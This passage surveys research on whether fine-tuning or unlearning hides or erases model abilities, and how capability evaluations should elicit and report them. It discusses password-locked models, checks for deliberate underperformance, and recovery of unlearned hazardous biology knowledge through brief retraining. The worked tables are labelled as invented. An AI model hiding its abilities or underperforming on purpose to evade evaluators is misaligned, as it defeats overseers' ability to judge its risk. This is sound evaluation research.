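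An experiment on this question would fine-tune models of several sizes from one family with the same recipe, then retrain copies from several checkpoints. It should compare relearning savings at checkpoints where the matched-minus-swapped gap has fallen by the same amount, because comparing the sizes at the same step would be misleading. If fine-tuning has cut a small model's gap from 0.60 to 0.10 by the same step that it has cut a large model's from 0.60 to 0.50, the large model will get back to 0.55 sooner, but only because it has less to regain. When the gaps have fallen equally, the large model will usually have trained for longer, so its representations will have had more time to drift. If it still shows the greater saving, the result is good evidence that size makes a loss of few-shot ability easier to reverse.

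## Decide whether the ability is hidden or erased

Researchers have proposed several conflicting definitions of hidden and erased abilities, so an ability that returns only after brief retraining could count as either.

### Competing definitions

Jain and colleagues define a capability as a correct mapping from inputs to outputs within a limited range of inputs. They divide each input x into a part that identifies the task and a part x_d that contains the data. A model M has the capability f if, for every x in the range, some layer l satisfies

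Read_l(M(x)) = f(x_d),

where Read_l is a linear readout, which computes its result from weighted sums of the activations at that layer. The range matters because a circuit for 8-bit addition can add, but only numbers of that size. A language model might likewise recognise sentiment in one language and not in another. Jain and colleagues call the definition idealised and don't expect every capability of a real model to fit it perfectly. It also doesn't require the model to use the information. If a fine-tuned model separates praise from complaint in a middle layer and then answers "True", it still has the sentiment capability.

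Suppose a model learns task A, then trains on task B, and its loss on A rises sharply. Zheng and colleagues call this forgetting spurious if further training on a third dataset returns the loss on A to its original level. The third dataset must share no knowledge with A or B, so that it can't teach A again. The definition doesn't limit the amount of retraining.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* counts a capability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger restores it without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise.

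The table applies these definitions to three models, each of which gives the right answers after only one kind of intervention.

| The only thing that recovers the right answers | Linear readout | Spurious forgetting | Recovery without weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear readout from a middle layer | Present | Forgotten | Erased |
| A translated prompt | Present for translated inputs only | Forgotten | Concealed |
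| Brief retraining on unrelated material | Absent | Spuriously forgotten, so hidden | Erased |

The definitions disagree in every row. The last row has a real counterpart in research on unlearning, where a model is deliberately trained to lose particular knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a Zephyr-7B model that had unlearned hazardous biology. The model scored 29.9% on four-option questions, not far above guessing. After retraining on five samples of material it was supposed to keep, it scored 62.4%, close to its 64.4% before unlearning. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* tested a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with the same method, using a readout of which answer option the model recognises as correct. The readout's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.46, which the paper classes as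 erasure. The two experiments may not have used the same copy of the model, but they show how the same kind of unlearning can count as erasure under one definition and as hiding under another.

Other papers define the distinction differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. An ability that returns only when the investigator adds a function vector would be latent by this definition, but the lie-detector paper doesn't include steering among its recovery methods. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) accepts only elicitation by a "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. It acknowledges that this leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out.

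*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) calls forgetting reversible if retraining a model on no more data than it unlearned nearly restores its performance. In models whose general performance had collapsed after unlearning, retraining worked, but neither adversarial prompts nor five demonstrations of the forgotten material did. However, the definition doesn't include a control model that was never trained on the material, and it allows retraining on the forgotten material itself, which could teach it again.

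In a few-shot prompt, the demonstrations identify the task, so the linear-readout definition requires two readouts. One predicts whether the review is favourable, and it works if the task function has survived. The other predicts which arbitrary label the demonstrations assign to the review. Because that assignment changes at random from prompt to prompt, this readout works only if the model has also read the demonstrations. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* similarly distinguishes recognising a familiar task, which doesn't require the pairing of inputs with labels, from learning a new mapping from the pairs.

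Retraining must share no knowledge with the lost task, which is also hard to ensure because few-shot practice on one task can improve few-shot learning on others.

### Grade the verdict by the cost of recovery

The investigator can report the step that restored the ability with the least effort, and how much of the loss it recovered, instead of choosing one definition. This proposal orders the tests as follows.

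| Least costly step that works | When it counts |
|---|---|
| A changed prompt | The base model keeps a clear gap on the new prompt, and the fine-tuned model's gap rises |
| More demonstrations | A never-trained control needs many more of them |
| An internal intervention | The intervention doesn't import the ability from the base model |
| Brief retraining | The model relearns with a clear saving over the never-trained control |
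| None of these | The verdict is "not recovered by the tests run" |

The order follows a principle that Feng and colleagues call minimal information injection. The more information a test adds to the model, the harder it is to tell whether the test uncovered an ability or taught it.

Even a prompt can add a lot of information. Feng and colleagues examine an attack that searches for a 100-token string to put in front of every question. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the string can carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000, or 1,500 bits. The attack had raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on a test of about 1,300 four-option questions. Specifying that many answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle have contained them. To show that this can happen, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the test questions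 until it overfitted, then used that copy to search for a string. The string raised the original model's accuracy on the same questions from 39.9% to 53.8%.

A prompt that a search has tuned to the model is therefore weaker evidence than a translation. The matched-minus-swapped gap gives some protection, because a fixed string can't contain a label assignment that the investigator draws at random for each prompt, but the string could still help the model sort the inputs into classes.

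*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) recommends soft prompts, which are trained prefixes like the one Wang and colleagues used with mT5, because a strong automated search is less likely than hand-written prompts to miss a capability. Soft prompts belong with the internal interventions because training them requires access to the model's internals and can add information. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) gives a reason to try internal interventions when prompts fail. In generative models that were learning to combine concepts in new ways, changing the activations produced the right outputs from about 6,000 training steps, much earlier than ordinary prompts did.

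The tests are ordered by how much each one adds, and success on one doesn't guarantee success on the next. The investigator should therefore report every test, including any that failed after an earlier one worked.

### Check that the recovery is real

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, suggest three checks for interpreting suppression: testing on inputs that don't contain the target, measuring the size of the output separately from how well it distinguishes inputs with the target from those without it, and specifying which parameters may change. They trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, to stop reporting one feature, B, while still reporting the others. They measured recovery by AUROC, the probability that the network's output is higher for a random input containing B than for a random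 one without it, where guessing gives 0.5.

In 100 models where B shared a direction with another feature, A, the suppressed output had an AUROC of 0.505. Restoring only the constant added to B's score raised the AUROC to 0.815. Taking the absolute value of the score also made the output larger, but the AUROC fell to 0.159 because the network now responded more strongly to inputs containing only A. An investigator who tested only inputs with B would have mistaken the larger output for recovery.

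A small output can also be about as informative as a large one. In a version of the network with a smooth activation function, the suppression training cut the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.853 to 0.851.

The result also depended on which weights training could change. Restoring the constant gave an AUROC of 0.820 when the compressing layer was frozen during training, but only 0.501 when that layer trained at the same rate as the rest.

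A prompt whose demonstrations have random labels is the few-shot equivalent of an input without the target. If the model still answers such prompts accurately after an intervention, it isn't learning the answers from the demonstrations. Output size corresponds to the total probability of the labels, and discrimination corresponds to whether the correct label ranks first. The investigator should also state which weights the original fine-tuning changed, since LoRA limits what fine-tuning can overwrite. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that large language models behave like their autoencoder, but the mistakes these checks prevent don't depend on the type of network.

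### Errors in both directions

A failed test doesn't show that an ability has been erased, because the investigator may have looked in the wrong place. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus that a negative result from a linear readout shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point. In the autoencoder whose compressing layer had also trained, a linear readout of B was close to chance, at 0.511, but a more flexible classifier reached 0.722. Adding a little noise to the activations reduced that to 0.502, so the remaining signal was weak.

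Retraining can also fail to reveal a hidden ability. Feng and colleagues found that unlearned models tended to need fewer samples to relearn when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. Xu and colleagues found that retraining on unrelated data brought abilities back more slowly than retraining on the forgotten material.

A few failed prompts also leave many untried. If 12 prompts drawn at random all fail, up to 22% of all prompts could still work, at 95% confidence. The prompts an investigator thinks of aren't a random sample, so the uncertainty is greater.

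A negative result shows only that the tests run did not recover the ability, so the report should list those tests. Comparing the model with a never-trained control can strengthen the case for erasure. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that researchers should judge unlearning by comparing the model's internal representations, not just its outputs, with those of a model retrained without the data. If a fine-tuned model matches the never-trained control on every test, erasure is the best explanation, although another test might still tell them apart.

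Investigators usually mistake an erased ability for a hidden one when their test teaches the ability. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors. The model was released before the questions were written, so it couldn't have seen them. Its accuracy on held-out questions still rose significantly, which they attribute to spurious correlations in the question set. If a model had unlearned these facts, an investigator could easily have mistaken the same rise for a recovery. Training on one set of data can therefore improve scores on another even when the two seem to share no knowledge, as the definition of spurious forgetting requires.

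A readout can also learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) recommends training the same readout on a control task whose answers are not in the activations, so the readout can solve it only by its own learning. A readout is informative if it does well on the real task and badly on the control.

The choice of score can make a hidden ability look erased or an erased one look hidden. Feng and colleagues found that, with a string found by search, an unlearned model almost regained its original accuracy when they scored its most probable answer letter, but improved little when they scored the text it wrote.

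### A worked record

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer fine-tunes a base model on entailment, and an investigator tests the final checkpoint on film reviews. The labels are "A" and "B", and their meaning changes at random from prompt to prompt. Each gap is measured on 1,000 prompts, so its margin of error is about 0.05. The control is a copy of the base model from early in pretraining, with the same fine-tuning.

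| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, original prompt, 8 demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gap, best of 12 changed prompts | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Gap, 128 demonstrations | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy with an instruction and no demonstrations | 92% | 89% | 58% |
| Linear readout of sentiment | 94% | 92% | 71% |
| Linear readout of the label the demonstrations assign | 79% | 52% | 50% |
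| Answers that follow a function vector from the base model | 81% | 77% | not run |
| Answers that follow a function vector from the fine-tuned model | 51% | 52% | not run |
| Gap after 60 steps of retraining on ordinary text | not run | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Steps of few-shot retraining on other tasks to reach a gap of 0.40 | not run | 60 | 400 |
| Steps of training to learn an unrelated rule | not run | 150 | 300 |

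The investigator chose the best changed prompt on one set of reviews and measured its gap on another. Both readouts scored about 50% on a control task with random labels, so they weren't learning the answers by themselves.

Some of these results suggest that fine-tuning left the few-shot ability intact, and others suggest that fine-tuning removed it. Much of the conflict disappears when the investigator separates the model's ability to perform the task from its ability to infer the task from demonstrations.

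The sentiment function survived fine-tuning. When instructed to say whether each review is positive or negative, the fine-tuned model scores within three points of the base model, and the readout of sentiment is almost as accurate as before fine-tuning. The base model's function vector also works in the fine-tuned model, so the later layers can still carry out the task.

The evidence on reading demonstrations is less consistent. The changed prompts produced no gap distinguishable from zero. With 128 demonstrations the gap rose to 0.07, but the control reached 0.05, so this isn't evidence that the ability survived. The readout of the assigned label is at chance. The fine-tuned model's own function vector fails in both models, so its heads no longer turn demonstrations into a usable representation of the task. Adding that vector at greater strength raised the total probability of "A" and "B"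 from 0.01 to 0.70, but the correct label ranked first only 52% of the time, so the intervention restored the answer format but not the ability.

Retraining, however, suggests that the ability is hidden rather than erased. The fine-tuned model needed 60 steps and the control 400, a saving of 85%. Part of this saving reflects the control's shorter pretraining. The control needed twice as many steps as the fine-tuned model on the unrelated rule, so a fairer figure for its few-shot retraining is about 200 steps, which reduces the saving to 1 − 60/200, or 70%. This correction is rough, but the saving would still be 40% if the control were four times slower in general.

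The fine-tuned model has therefore kept something that helps it regain few-shot learning. The whole ability is probably not still there, hidden by a shifted task prior, because more demonstrations or a little ordinary text should then have brought it back. More plausibly, fine-tuning damaged some of the heads that compare demonstrations and left others intact. The investigator could check this by scoring the induction heads and function-vector heads in both models.

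The verdict has two parts:

- **Sentiment function:** hidden. An instruction that names the task recovers it almost completely.
- **Reading of demonstrations:** damaged but not fully erased. Neither 12 changed prompts, 128 demonstrations nor function vectors recovered it. Few-shot retraining on other tasks did, with a saving of about 70% over the adjusted control.

Under the lie-detector paper's criterion, the sentiment function would count as concealed and the ability to read demonstrations as erased. It is unclear how to classify the ability to read demonstrations under Zheng and colleagues' definition, because the retraining tasks also gave the model practice in it.

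Given what Luo and colleagues found, the verdict applies only to this checkpoint, and it depends heavily on the control. If the control had needed only 120 steps, the adjusted figure would have been 60, the same as for the fine-tuned model, and the verdict on reading demonstrations would have been "not recovered by the tests run".

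## Report hidden abilities in capability evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often to help a developer or government decide whether the model is safe to release. Evaluators usually test the fine-tuned model in its standard prompt format, but a user with a different prompt, more demonstrations or access to fine-tuning may get better results from the same model. Drawing out a model's full performance is called *elicitation*. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration.

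### What evaluators do now

METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advises evaluators to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work on it. METR recommends that they do at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, improve the model's performance on one set of tasks, and measure it on another.

Evaluators should fix any remaining failures that are spurious, meaning that a little training or a bug fix would remove them on almost any task. Refusals and badly formatted answers are examples. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, count against the model if they survive a good-faith attempt to fix them.

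A loss of few-shot ability could count as either a spurious or a real failure. If the model answers a trivia question with "True", the failure looks spurious. But METR lists difficulty in using information from earlier in the context as a real failure, and a model that ignores its demonstrations has that difficulty. An evaluator who hasn't tried changing the prompt or briefly retraining the model could therefore record a hidden ability as a missing one. METR said in 2024 that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the types of failure behave as it expects.

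Developers make similar commitments in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies and finds that seven include a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities. The table shows what four of them say about elicitation and the timing of tests.

| Developer | Elicitation | When it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | At least basic fine-tuning for instructions, tool use and fewer refusals | Again after a large capability gain, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation |
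| OpenAI | A version that almost never refuses; fine-tuning if it will release the weights | Again if it enables fine-tuning or releases the weights |
| Microsoft | Fine-tuning on the tested capability, or better prompts and tools | During pretraining, after it and before deployment, then at least every six months |
| Google DeepMind | Tools and other additions that later users are likely to have | Before the first release, and after a material increase in performance |

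The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers for state-of-the-art elicitation and names fine-tuning as one technique.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists methods that leave the model's weights unchanged: better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. It also recommends setting a baseline, running a pilot study and reporting negative results.

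Microsoft's tests during and after pretraining come closest to testing a base checkpoint, but Microsoft runs them to decide whether a model needs a deeper assessment, not to find abilities that later fine-tuning weakened.

Most results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 come from the final version of the model with its safeguards on. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic also tested snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. This reduces the risk of underestimating the model's abilities, but taking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result.

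A helpful-only model can also have lost few-shot ability, because removing refusals doesn't undo the rest of instruction tuning. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a description of how Anthropic checked its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Another model graded 1,000 transcripts from the tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance. This check would also miss lost few-shot ability if the model tried its best at the wrong task, since that is neither a refusal nor deliberate underperformance.

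Evaluators seem to rarely vary the number of examples in the prompt. Anthropic did something similar on one biological design task, where Claude Opus 5 worked either from scratch or with eight graded reports of earlier attempts by another model. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model overall, or slightly better without the reports, but slightly worse on all but one measure with them. The runs with reports also had a 24-hour limit on tool use instead of two hours, and twice as many tokens, so we can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the extra time and tokens.

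### What difference elicitation makes

The most direct measurement comes from OpenAI's work before it released the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

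On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After fine-tuning, the model outscored the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. In cybersecurity, where the original model never refused, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning raised scores by no more than the margin of error. Three other methods, including supervised fine-tuning and repeated attempts, each added at most four points.

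Elicitation therefore helped most where safety training had hidden something. But the training used for elicitation also included biology material, and there was no never-trained control, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement was new learning. Refusals are also easy to notice, whereas a model whose task prior has shifted in fine-tuning may confidently answer a different question, and the evaluator may conclude that it lacks the skill.

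Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to show certain abilities only when given a password, then tested ways to elicit those abilities without it. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task. Few-shot prompting worked moderately well overall, and steering the models' activations did not work. They recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

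In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to fully restore a locked ability. It could also unlock other abilities, even ones behind a different password. This resembles the prediction that if a shared shift hides several tasks, retraining on one should help with the others. Fine-tuning may be less reliable without good examples, and evaluators may not have them if the model's hidden skill exceeds the skill of the people writing the examples.

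These results show that a prompt-only evaluation can miss an ability, but they don't measure how often this happens in released models. A password gives a model a clear rule for when to hide an ability, while ordinary fine-tuning may suppress some parts of the ability and damage others.

The answer format can also change the conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, a difference the easier format had hidden.

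Reed and colleagues also examined the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none gave full details of the elicitation. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much the scores might have risen with more effort.

### What to put in the report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that covers the model version, active safeguards, elicitation techniques, number of runs, uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. An evaluator can make these items more specific for few-shot ability.

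| Item | What the evaluator states |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact version and active safeguards, and whether the evaluator also tested the base model, earlier snapshots or a helpful-only version |
| Prompt formats | Every format tried, including plain text, and the separate questions used to choose the best one |
| Demonstrations | The numbers tried, such as 0, 8, 64 and 256, how the evaluator drew and ordered them, and the matched-minus-swapped gap where the task allows it |
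| Scoring | The answer format, and scores for both label probabilities and written answers |
| Retraining | The data, number of examples, steps, learning rate and cost, with the same figures for a control |
| Results | The score and margin of error at each level of effort, including attempts that failed |
| Access | Which users could make the same effort |

An evaluator who can only send text to the model can't fill in the retraining row and should report the result as a lower bound. OpenAI treats even the results of its own one-time elicitation as a lower bound, because prompting methods and tools keep improving.

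METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team can check this by trying to beat the score. METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the procedure recovers the full score. To test for hidden few-shot ability, the evaluator could instead fine-tune a base model on entailment, stop while brief retraining can still restore the ability, and check that the procedure finds it.

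In this invented example, an evaluator tests an open-weight chat model on 1,000 four-option questions about a hazardous subject. The control is a similar model whose developer removed the subject from its pretraining data. Each score has a margin of error of about three points.

| Effort | Who could make it | Released model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual chat prompt, no demonstrations | Any user | 24% | 23% |
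| Best of six formats, 8 demonstrations | Any user | 31% | 25% |
| Same format, 256 demonstrations | Any user with enough solved questions | 43% | 30% |
| 50 steps of retraining on unrelated text | Anyone who can fine-tune the model | 58% | 26% |
| 5,000 steps on solved questions from the subject | A funded team with expert data | 71% | 66% |

Results from the usual prompt alone would suggest that the model is guessing. The evaluator should instead report accuracy of 24% to 43% for users who can only send text, 58% after 50 steps of retraining, and 71% after extensive training on the subject.

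The fourth row is the strongest evidence of a hidden ability. The last row is much weaker evidence of what the model already knew, because the control reached 66% with the same training.

An evaluator can combine these scores with the verdict on whether the ability is hidden or erased. The verdict describes what the model kept, and a decision-maker can use the range of scores to see what each kind of user could get from it.

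### How much effort should count

A hidden ability may matter little if no realistic user can reach it. Most users of a chat service, for example, will never see a skill that takes a training cluster and thousands of expert solutions to recover. An evaluator who counts a skill taught by heavy retraining as the model's own could also lead a developer to restrict a harmless model. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* similarly warns that METR's method may overestimate a model if evaluators treat real failures as spurious. METR also doesn't expect evaluators to rule out every possible improvement, since a team that tried 100 strategies might find one that works.

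The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that, for practical reasons, developers can use easier tests with weaker elicitation if they are running the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. This works if scores on the easier tests rise as the model approaches the threshold. But when an ability is suppressed, the score can stay near chance while the ability improves from one model to the next. A quick check, such as a plain-text prompt or a few steps of retraining, would make the policy safer without requiring a full evaluation each time.

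The argument for counting more effort is that outsiders may be able to retrain the model. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't control how others train the model and can rarely take the release back. In *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a rigorous test of such a release should cover the changes an attacker could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. It concluded that gpt-oss did not reach its "High" risk level in biology or cybersecurity even after OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning services raise a similar concern because customers can retrain the model without holding the weights, though the provider can still screen their data and withdraw access.

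For a public-weight model, it may not matter much to an attacker whether fine-tuning recovers a skill or teaches it, but it matters to the evaluator. If the skill was hidden, someone may find an easier way to bring it out, perhaps with a prompt, so the evaluation is more likely to overestimate the effort required. If the training taught the skill, the same data might teach it to another public model, in which case the release adds less to the existing risk. Testing this requires fine-tuning the other models with equal effort. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the open models they compared with gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that this underestimates the worst those models could do.

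The amount of effort should therefore depend on who will have access and what resources they could use. Both AISI and Microsoft adopt this principle, but it only helps if the evaluator gives numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft's policy 75% for linking elicitation to the resources of possible attackers, and notes that the policy could specify those resources and how much computation the fine-tuning uses. Without that information, a fixed limit such as 50 steps would be arbitrary. For a model that accepts only text, the main result should come from the best prompt and the largest practical number of demonstrations, with a short retraining run as a warning of what a better prompt might reveal. For a model with public weights, the main result should include retraining with the resources of the most capable attacker the evaluator considers realistic.
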